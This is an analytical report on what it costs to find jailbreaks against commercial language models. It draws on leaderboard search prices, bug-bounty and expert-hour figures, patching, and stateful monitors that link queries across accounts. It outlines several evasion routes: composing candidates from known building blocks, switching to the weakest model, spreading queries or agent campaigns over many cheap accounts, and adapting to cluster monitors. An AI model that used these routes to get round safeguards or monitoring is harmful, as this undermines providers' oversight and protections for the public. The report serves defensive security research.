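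The two measures can rank domains differently. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but by estimated price it is the most expensive of the four domains where jailbreaks were found, at $206. The correction for near-duplicates probably explains much of the reversal, since it removes most of the advantage of having many working candidates. The $24 can be lower than the overall $58 because a jailbreak that works in several domains counts in each of them but only once in the overall figure.

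FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), blurs this distinction by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". But $58 is the average cost of jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and none of them was universal in biology.

Biology may be better protected because the providers screen it separately. Grok's and Gemini's systems blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered. In the other domains, Gemini's blocked almost none. But blocking plain requests doesn't guarantee protection against jailbreaks. Grok's system also blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests, yet Grok's lowest estimated jailbreak price is for chemistry.

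### What "above $14,200" means

If the pool contains no universal jailbreak, W is zero and the price is infinite. In that case, Timm and colleagues set W to 3, the upper limit given by the rule of three at 95% confidence. With 1,000 random candidates, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still work. If 0.3% did work, an attacker would need to try 333 on average to find one, and a pool of 100 million would contain 300,000 working combinations.

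The $14,200 is therefore the average cost of the search if working jailbreaks are as common as is consistent with the data. If they are rarer, the average cost is higher, and if there are none, the search will fail however much the attacker spends. Timm and colleagues make a stronger claim, that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much. But the bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100, for less than a third of the average cost.

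The exact figure of $14,200 also fits the formula poorly. The bound should vary with each model's price per query and be several times higher for an attacker who skips the screen, but the published tables give the same figure for all of these cases. A safer reading is "probably thousands of dollars or more, for this kind of search".

A different kind of search can succeed where FAR.AI's fails. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because the bound covers only jailbreaks drawn from FAR.AI's pool.

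By the same sampling argument, if 6.3% of random candidates work on Grok, then millions of the 100 million combinations probably do. Blocking only the 63 that the test found would barely change an attacker's chances, so providers of the weaker models need defenses that work against whole classes of combinations.

### Random and expert-composed candidates

On Grok, 385 of the expert's 500 candidates (77%) were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46.2% and 1.8%. An attacker trying random candidates would need an average of about 16 attempts on Grok and 56 on Gemini to find one that works, compared with 1.3 and 2.2 using the expert's list.

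At these yields, the cost of confirming a candidate matters more than the cost of finding it. If 80% of candidates pass the screen, the average is 84 queries per candidate, which saves little compared with 103. An attacker with a list this good could skip the screen, or even skip confirmation and start using the first candidate.

Many of the expert's universal jailbreaks worked in three or more domains, while most of those from the random search worked in only one. The expert's candidates had not been tuned to any particular model or domain, so a tuned set might have done even better.

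Across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model, the average success rates of random and expert candidates have a rank correlation of 0.93. This supports the claim that a cheap random search can show a developer which domains need attention first. Timm and colleagues go further and conclude that expertise sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. The correlation cannot establish this because it compares averages, and the two sets of candidates may exploit different flaws within a domain. Some agreement was also likely from the start, since both sets use the same building blocks and the same 23 types of attack. With only ten points, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.7.

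Random search is a much poorer guide to how exposed a model is. Gemini looks 3.5 times as hard to break as Grok when measured with random candidates, but only 1.7 times as hard with expert candidates. A developer who saw that 1.8% of random candidates worked might think the problem was small, although nearly half of one expert's candidates worked on the same model.

The gap between 6.3% and 77% also suggests how much an adaptive search might gain. Because the random candidates include each building block independently, Timm and colleagues could measure each block's effect on the success rate. The five blocks that the expert favored most all raised it, while five that the expert left out had little effect or lowered it. A surrogate model fitted to the random results could learn at least some of these effects and use them to compose better candidates, but Timm and colleagues did not try this.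 The adaptive search would need paid queries to learn what the expert already knew from earlier attacks, and the comparison omits the cost of those attacks.

### Costs that the price leaves out

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The launch post estimates that a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes, but Timm and colleagues then had to adapt most of them, because providers patch prompts that circulate widely, and write software to combine and test them. If that work took one person a 40-hour week at $50 an hour, it would cost $2,000, almost 20 times the $102 price of a chemistry jailbreak for Grok. An attacker who obtained a similar toolkit from someone else would avoid most of this cost.

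An attacker also needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. FAR.AI's judge uses a language model to check whether each reply complies with the request, is relevant, and contains at least half of the harmful content listed in a rubric. The formula's price per query covers only the target model's tokens, not these checks. The researchers built the rubrics from the answers of an open-weight model whose safeguards they had broken. An attacker who can build the same judge therefore already has a model that answers the requests, and needs the commercial model only if its answers are better.

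The dollar price also leaves out account bans. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists account enforcement among its safeguards. A search that tries 16 candidates at 17.5 queries each sends 280 harmful queries, any of which could lead to a ban.

All of these costs make the published prices too low, but the lack of adaptive attacks raises them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to be particularly useful against the most robust models, where fixed candidates tend to stop making progress. Adaptive search is therefore most likely to change the prices for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol.

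The price also doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak can do. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use. FAR.AI's 75% bar measures scope, and the search price relates to ease of use. Nobody checked whether the answers were technically accurate or would have helped a real attacker, and the people who validated the judge were not experts in the five domains.

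### Successes that the judge missed

If the judge misses 23.6% of real successes for every candidate, a candidate that works on 85% of requests will score about 65% and have only about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 54 successes in the final stage. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. The stated 75% bar may therefore be much stricter in practice, which would make universal jailbreaks look rarer and more expensive than they are.

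The judge's miss rate was highest in biology, where it missed a third of the successes. If these errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and would usually not be counted as universal. This weakens the finding that Grok and Gemini have no universal jailbreaks in biology.

But the judge's errors are probably not spread evenly. Ten of the expert's candidates passed the bar in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3, which would be surprising if even a perfect candidate usually failed. The judge may mostly miss borderline answers, and strong candidates may produce fewer of those. The estimate for biology also rests on only 60 successful replies, so the true share missed could be from 23% to 46%. People could settle the question at little cost by labeling all the biology replies from a few of the best candidates.

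Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect the comparison between models. This seems right for the two weaker models, Gemini and Grok 4.3, where the judge missed 24.7% and 23.0% of successes. The miss rate could not be checked for Claude and GPT, because people found no successful jailbreaks in the 200 replies they labelled from earlier versions. That result is reassuring, since it means the judge had no successes to miss in those replies.

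### Newer models

FAR.AI's published prices cover models from July 2026, and providers have since released several newer ones. Other organizations have tested some of these, but their measures can't be converted into dollars. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In its November 2026 results, this was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse with Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% and 2.9% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

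An average success rate of 5.7% could mean that about one attack in 18 works on every request, in which case the model would have many universal jailbreaks. It could also mean that every attack works on only about one request in 18, and then the model would have none. To estimate FAR.AI's price for a newer model, a tester would need each attack's success rate.

Rankings can also change quickly. In August, F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of the security vendor's own index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. F5 Labs' later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has Grok 4.7 High in third place. July's prices are therefore a poor guide to Grok's current safeguards, although F5's index uses a different method from FAR.AI's and does not show that a universal jailbreak for Grok now costs more than $14,200.

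A model can also be expensive to jailbreak because it refuses too many harmless requests from ordinary users. A model that refused everything would be impossible to jailbreak. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests, including some under common forms of attack, with answers to harmless ones. FAR.AI's prices do not account for whether a model answers harmless requests.

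### An attacker who can switch models

An attacker can choose whichever model is cheapest to break among those capable enough for the task. For chemistry in July, that was Grok, at $102, and further improvements to Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol would not have raised this lowest price. If Grok's developer alone had fixed its safeguards, the lowest price would have risen to $307, the price for Gemini. It would have passed $14,200 only if Gemini's developer had fixed its safeguards too.

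The attacker does not need to know which model is weakest. Running the same candidates on all four would cost roughly four times as much as running them only on the weakest, if their prices per query were similar. That is still only about $400 for chemistry. It would also quadruple the number of harmful queries and let four providers see them, so the greater risk of exposure may matter more than the extra money.

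This is the reasoning behind the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with the leaderboard. In it, FAR.AI asks every leading developer to resist a set of widely accessible jailbreaks, using defenses that some of them already run. A shared minimum raises the lowest price of a jailbreak across developers, which one developer's extra effort cannot do while other developers' models stay cheap to jailbreak.

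An attacker benefits from switching to a less protected model only if that model can do the task. If only the best-defended model can do it, the attacker has to pay the price of jailbreaking that model. Strong safeguards are therefore most valuable on a model that is much more capable than the others, and they lose value as less protected models catch up.

Models with downloadable weights are even cheaper to jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain tested. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, another such model, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests but on up to 99.4% under attack, in a test that included biology. The estimated price of a universal jailbreak in biology was above $14,200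 for each of the four commercial models, but an attacker who found Kimi K3.1 Pro capable enough would have had no reason to pay it.

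## Expert hours and bug bounties as measures of difficulty

FAR.AI's random search found nothing that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a rough lower bound on the cost of breaking them. Most evidence about well-defended models comes from skilled people who attack them directly. Developers recruit these people through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, and the British government employs its own. Both usually measure difficulty in hours of work.

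### Two contests at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests to break an early version of the company's safeguard classifiers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use.

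The second contest was a week-long public demo in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat exchanges with the model over about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic decided that only one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer and rework the approach for several questions. Anthropic had offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

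The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed flaws as they appeared.

The number of hours per success depends heavily on what counts as a success. All 339 participants passed the first question, or one pass per 11 hours. The figure rises to 925 hours per participant who passed all eight questions, and to 3,700 hours for the single universal jailbreak. Because every counted participant passed the first question, the count probably leaves out people who never passed any. If their hours are missing too, all three figures are too low.

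Developers and attackers can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

### How little one success reveals

Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour. The number they find in a contest of fixed length then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k successes is

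e^(−m) × m^k / k!,

where m is the expected number. After one success, the 95% confidence interval for m runs from 0.025 to 5.57. At the lower end, the contest would have had only a 2.5% chance of producing any success, and at the upper end only a 2.5% chance of producing as few as one. Dividing 3,700 hours by these two values puts the average time per universal jailbreak anywhere from about 660 to 146,000 hours.

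The interval also depends on the rule for ending the contest. If Anthropic had stopped at the first universal jailbreak, after 3,700 hours, the lower bound would be about 1,000 hours instead of 660.

With so much uncertainty, the two contests do not show that the prototype was harder to break than the demo system. If both systems had yielded one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour contest would have had a 44% chance of ending without one.

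The rate was probably not constant either. All four people who passed every question did so in the last two days, perhaps because they had learned from earlier attempts, or because Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. If learning matters, 40 hours from one person are more likely to succeed than one hour from each of 40 people, and a total of 3,700 hours doesn't show how the time was divided.

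### Bounties on the 2026 classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four later systems at Anthropic. The oldest checks inputs and outputs separately. The exchange classifier evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. The two-stage system passes everything through a small classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations, which requires almost no extra compute.

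The researchers count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak has to reach that level of detail on all eight. The ranges in the table come from applying the Poisson calculation to the published counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% range) | Universal jailbreaks |
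|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four. Its measured rate is the lowest, but that rate is based on one discovery. If the production system were as easy to break as the oldest system, there would still be about a 15% chance that it would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two. The three newer systems together give better evidence of progress, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. A gap at least that large in their favor would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, although one skilled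 person may find several flaws.

Anthropic also changed the contests for the last two systems, giving participants free access, sample questions and the grading criteria, and raising the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped attackers, so the comparison may understate the improvement. But the company also replaced four of the eight questions, which could have shifted the results in either direction.

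The person who found the production system's one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. All participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, almost 58 times as long. The 30-hour figure understates the search effort because it leaves out the time of everyone who failed. Query counts also understate the effort when researchers average only over successful runs, as Chao and colleagues did.

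Both numbers are imprecise measures of work. Participants estimated their own discovery times, while the total comes from activity logs divided into five-minute intervals. The logs miss time that people spend thinking or writing software without sending anything. The production contest also averaged 114 queries an hour, or one every 32 seconds, so participants probably used scripts for many of them, and these hours include some automated work.

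A bounty also tests a system only against the people who enter. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert time at the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often in cooperation with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older system and over seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

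Much of this increase comes from what the experts already knew. On the older system they used a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. On the newer system they had to develop a new attack. The ratio does not show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder, because it compares looking up an attack with inventing one. That difference still matters in practice, since most would-be attackers can only look attacks up.

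The 40-fold figure is also based on only one search per system. If the experts had a constant chance of success per minute, search times would follow an exponential distribution, and a 42-fold difference between two single times would be compatible with average times that differ by a factor of 1.1 to about 1,600. Search times should vary less than this when the experts use a known attack, but repeating the searches with other experts would still be useful.

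The time needed to break a model varies across domains and developers almost as much as it did between the two systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's safeguards team, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. Giving a single number of hours for a model can therefore be badly misleading, particularly if the developer has concentrated its defenses on the domain tested.

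More capable models are not reliably harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute used data from a public attack competition it ran with Gray Swan to compare models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. The correlation can't establish that cause, but it is evidence against the idea that models will become secure simply by becoming more capable.

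Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". The institute's times come from specialists who have attacked many models and have their own tools, and it expects a novice to take far longer. Its experts broke every system they tested, which avoids the problem of searches that end without a result, but the times describe some of the best attackers rather than typical ones.

### Current models

The most recent figures are less complete. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* summarizes the tests of Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards before its June 2026 launch. A public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak but two jailbreaks for specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none, though other outside testers found a handful.

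Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is compatible, by the rule of three, with an average rate as high as one every 333 hours. A system as hard to break as the 2025 demo appeared to be, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, would pass such a test 76% of the time. The Fable 5 bounty therefore can't establish that the newer safeguards are stronger. It also covered cyber misuse rather than chemical weapons.

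Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because critical is the top level on Anthropic's severity scale, and severity also depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools.

According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for a recent OpenAI model. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns.

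*Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, but that doesn't mean a jailbreak takes experts five times as many hours to find, because an attacker can abandon the attacks that no longer work and concentrate on those that do.

### What the labour costs and what a bounty pays

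At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the 3,700 hours in Anthropic's demo would cost $185,000. That is more than nine times the $20,000 top prize and more than three times the $55,000 that Anthropic paid out. The 3,000 hours in the earlier bounty would cost $150,000, ten times its $15,000 top reward. Demo participants earned about $15 an hour on average, and nearly all earned nothing, so many probably took part for the challenge or the recognition.

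An attacker might not have to pay $185,000 for the same result. For the production classifiers, the successful participant's 30 hours were worth $1,500 at the same wage, and all participants' 1,736 hours were worth $86,800. An attacker who could tell in advance who would succeed would pay close to the lower amount, while one who hired participants at random would pay closer to the higher amount on average.

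The reward can still attract people who expect to do better than average. For someone who values their time at $50 an hour and expects to spend 30 hours, a $35,000 reward is worth pursuing if the chance of winning it is above about 4%.

A paid bounty shows that at least one person was willing to find and hand over a jailbreak for that reward. Participants may attack the system openly without risking prosecution, so an attacker who has to hide would want more money for the same work. But the developer sets the reward, so raising the maximum from $15,000 to $35,000 does not show that jailbreaks became more than twice as expensive to find.

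An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because a jailbreak may be too difficult to find, the reward may be too small to attract the right people, or someone may have found a jailbreak and not reported it. Reporting a jailbreak usually means giving up its future use, so a person who could earn more than the reward by using or selling it has a financial reason to stay silent. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around its safeguards.

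### Reuse, sharing and patching

A universal jailbreak is reusable, so the cost of finding it is spread over every request it unlocks:

cost per use = discovery cost / uses before the provider fixes the flaw + cost of each request.

If a vulnerability costs $185,000 to find, an attacker who gets ten answers before the fix pays $18,500 per answer, and one who gets 1,000 pays $185 per answer.

Sharing a jailbreak divides its cost among more people, but it also exposes the jailbreak sooner. Suppose each use has a one in 1,000 chance of alerting the provider, which then fixes the flaw immediately. The jailbreak lasts for 1,000 uses on average, whether one person makes all of them or 50 people share them, so the cost per use is $185 in both cases.

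A delay between noticing the flaw and fixing it lowers the average cost. If the fix takes two weeks, one attacker who sends 20 requests a day gets 280 extra uses, and the average cost falls to about $145. Fifty attackers at that pace get 14,000 extra uses, and it falls to about $12. A fast fix is therefore most valuable when many people share the jailbreak.

Anthropic includes some of these considerations in its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets the top score if the technique is public and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing a technique can therefore make a jailbreak more severe without any change to the model. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Anthropic can also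 raise the rating if a fix would take a long time.

Anthropic had to fix a jailbreak soon after it released Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that Amazon researchers used to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have.

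The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report. An attacker who understands why it worked may find a variant with less effort than the original took. Developers can at least stop old jailbreaks from coming back. OpenAI tests new models such as GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

How much a fix helps also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs only one set of instructions may get them before the provider notices, and a later fix can't take them back. A fix does more against someone who relies on the model for months of hacking, because they lose access and have to search for another flaw. Finding flaws before release helps in both cases. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes how Anthropic invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet deployed, so no one could misuse a reported flaw before it was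 fixed.

Developers can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. As long as those copies remain useful, each new use of a vulnerability spreads the cost of finding it over more uses.

### Two readings of rising hours

The longer attack times may mean that safeguards now deter most attackers. A casual attacker who would try a public jailbreak for ten minutes is unlikely to spend days inventing a new one, and a novice might still fail after days of work. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can also give society time to prepare before cheaper, poorly protected models become as capable.

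On the other reading, the hours mostly measure labour that software will soon replace. If automation did 95% of the work in the 1,736-hour contest, the labour cost would fall from $86,800 to $4,340, not counting the cost of computing. Some of this kind of work is already automated. OpenAI uses intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks in its own systems, and FAR.AI's automated search broke two commercial models for under $300 each. Davies reports that attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defenses improved.

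Both readings can be right about different attackers. The two-stage classifiers withstood 569,000 queries from bounty participants but not attacks by experts with automated tools, so they probably deter people without such tools much more than people with them. That gap will shrink if good attack software becomes easy to obtain. Testers could track it by recording human hours, queries and computing costs separately, and by running the same test with and without automation. Otherwise, they could see the hours an expert needs by hand rise and miss a fall in the total cost of an attack.

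## Monitoring across queries and the cost of being noticed

Automation can remove most of the labour from a search, but it also produces many queries, which the provider may notice depending on how it examines them. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) describes most deployed safeguard classifiers as stateless, meaning that the verdict on a query does not depend on any earlier query. Thousands of blocked attempts therefore don't make the next one more likely to be blocked. If a stateless classifier blocks 9,999 of every 10,000 variants of a request, an attacker who tries 10,000 random variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

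Stateful monitoring keeps a record of earlier queries and judges groups of them together, so a failure can count against the attacker. Suppose that each query succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of getting the account closed. The chance that an account succeeds before it closes is then about

p / (p + d).

If p is 1 in 10,000 and d is 1 in 1,000, this is 9%, and the attacker needs 11 accounts on average. If d is 1 in 100, the attacker needs about 101. The attacker keeps what they have learned when an account is closed, so an adaptive search can resume from a new account where the old one stopped.

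A provider can link queries by counting suspicious ones from the same account, grouping similar ones regardless of who sent them, or looking at their timing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which many accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods.

### From image classifiers to language models

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built what they believed was the first defense to use query history against searches for misclassified images. Such a search alters a picture slightly, checks the classifier's answer and repeats, so it sends thousands of nearly identical pictures. The detector keeps a separate history for each user and handles each new picture in three steps:

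1. A neural network turns the picture into 256 numbers, arranged so that pictures that look alike are close together.
2. The detector finds the 50 nearest pictures in the user's history and averages their distances from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack, and the provider can close the account.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order. Comparing each picture with more neighbours allows a stricter threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the detector cannot flag anything until it has stored enough pictures for the comparison.

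The two standard attacks tested still succeeded every time, but one triggered 288 detections in about 14,720 queries and the other 6,377 in about 325,200. If every detection closes an account, an attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce a single altered picture. Both attacks triggered one detection per 51 queries, which is the detector's maximum rate, because it clears its history after each detection and needs 50 stored pictures before it can check the next one.

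Chen and colleagues also adapted the attacks to the detector. The most effective version succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections in about 13,400 queries. The standard attack used slightly more queries but triggered 288 detections, and so lost about three times as many accounts. The number of queries alone therefore does not determine how often a search is detected.

How long the provider remembers queries also affects how much time and money an attack takes. Chen and colleagues estimate that with a 100-hour history, an attacker who uses a single account and avoids every detection would need over a year to find one altered picture. Keeping each user's last 10,000 queries instead would raise the cost of the search from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing 100 hours of history for the heaviest permitted user would cost the provider at most $0.14 a month. These estimates are for tiny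 pictures and an attacker who does not know how the detector works.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes later detectors for images, such as Blacklight and PIHA, that use faster approximations of similarity.

Sabolić and colleagues explain why text is harder to monitor. An attacker can reword a request freely, so the monitor has to compare meanings. Ordinary chatbot users also send many similar requests, so a group of similar queries is not suspicious in itself. Because an attacker can use many accounts, keeping a separate history for each user is not enough.

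### A monitor that works across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that compares each request with traffic from all users. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor computes an embedding of the same text.
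3. The monitor compares this embedding with the average of each existing cluster of conversations. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores the request with its score and removes exact duplicates.
5. If the request's own score is high, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious related ones and decides whether to allow it.

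A cluster triggers a review only if it holds a minimum number of suspicious conversations and their highest scores add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a single request triggers a review at a score of 0.8, and a cluster does so when its five highest scores total more than 2. Five requests that each score 0.45 would pass individually, but together they total 2.25 and trigger a review.

The monitor stays fast because it compares each request with clusters instead of individual conversations. If a million stored conversations form 5,000 clusters, each request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second language model is slower, but few requests reach it, and about 99% of traffic in the tests had almost no extra delay.

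Brown and colleagues tested the stateful monitor on campaigns in which AI agents spread one hacking task over many accounts. They hid these campaigns among benign conversations and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests. With ten times as many benign conversations as harmful ones, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while interrupting 2.4% to 3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation alone caught 75% while interrupting 2.7%.

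With a hundred benign conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of the harmful ones at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the best standard monitor at the same rate. At a more aggressive setting, it caught 85% while interrupting 4.3% of benign conversations, whereas the standard monitor had to interrupt 9% to catch as many. The stateful monitor's advantage shrank as benign traffic grew, and a commercial service may have a much higher proportion of benign conversations than this test did. Refusing one request also doesn't necessarily end a campaign, since the attacker's other accounts may still be open.

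These campaigns were attempts to use a model for a harmful task, not searches for a jailbreak. Brown and colleagues' best evidence on jailbreak searches comes from a two-month exercise in which six people attacked successive versions of the monitor, using 1,159 user identities in 2,985 sessions. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because people reused variants of the same attack after switching identities. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. The exercise also showed that ambiguous examples caused false alarms by staying in a cluster's memory too long and making later requests look worse.

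Sabolić and colleagues found in November 2026 that cluster monitoring cut the success rate of one unmodified automated search from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attackers who adapted to the monitoring succeeded again.

### The price of flagged queries

Studies of search efficiency usually count every query equally. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that this is misleading, because a query that the system flags can lead to throttling or a suspended account. The total number of queries may then matter less than the number flagged.

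Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reported in February that an automated search beat two deployed classifiers, Anthropic's with about 660,000 queries ($330) and OpenAI's with about 800,000 ($210), on accounts exempt from bans. Those prices would be much higher for an attacker whose accounts the provider could close. If N is the number of queries, f the share flagged, b the number of flags that closes an account and a the price of a new one, the accounts cost

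N × f × a / b.

Suppose the provider flags half of 660,000 queries and closes an account after ten flags. The search then needs 330,000 / 10 = 33,000 accounts. At an assumed $1 each, the accounts cost $33,000, or 100 times as much as the queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives some support for assuming that half are flagged, since it puts the share at about half for image attacks that use only the classifier's decision. The share could be quite different for text.

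The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Multiple of the $330 for queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 33,000 | $33,000 | 100 |
| Provider flags 5% of queries | 3,300 | $3,300 | 10 |
| One flag closes an account | 330,000 | $330,000 | 1,000 |
| Slow reviews let each account send 1,000 queries | 660 | $660 | 2 |
| Accounts cost $0.10 | 33,000 | $3,300 | 10 |
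| Accounts cost $4.93 | 33,000 | about $163,000 | about 490 |
| Identity checks raise the price to $50 | 33,000 | $1.65 million | 5,000 |

Slow enforcement helps the attacker most. Flags that a person reviews days later barely hinder an automated search, because the account may already have sent all its queries.

The prices of $0.10 and $4.93 are real averages for verifying a phone number by text message, one step in opening a fake account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports them for Britain and Japan, respectively, in the year to July 2025. The average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the United States and $3.24 in Australia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification.

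A verification does not always produce a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a buyer pays $0.26 for each attempt and 21% succeed, a working account costs about $1.24. The data cover social media and shopping sites, among others, and an AI account may also need a valid payment card. An assumed price of $1 is therefore plausible for a lightly checked account, but it could easily be several times too low or too high.

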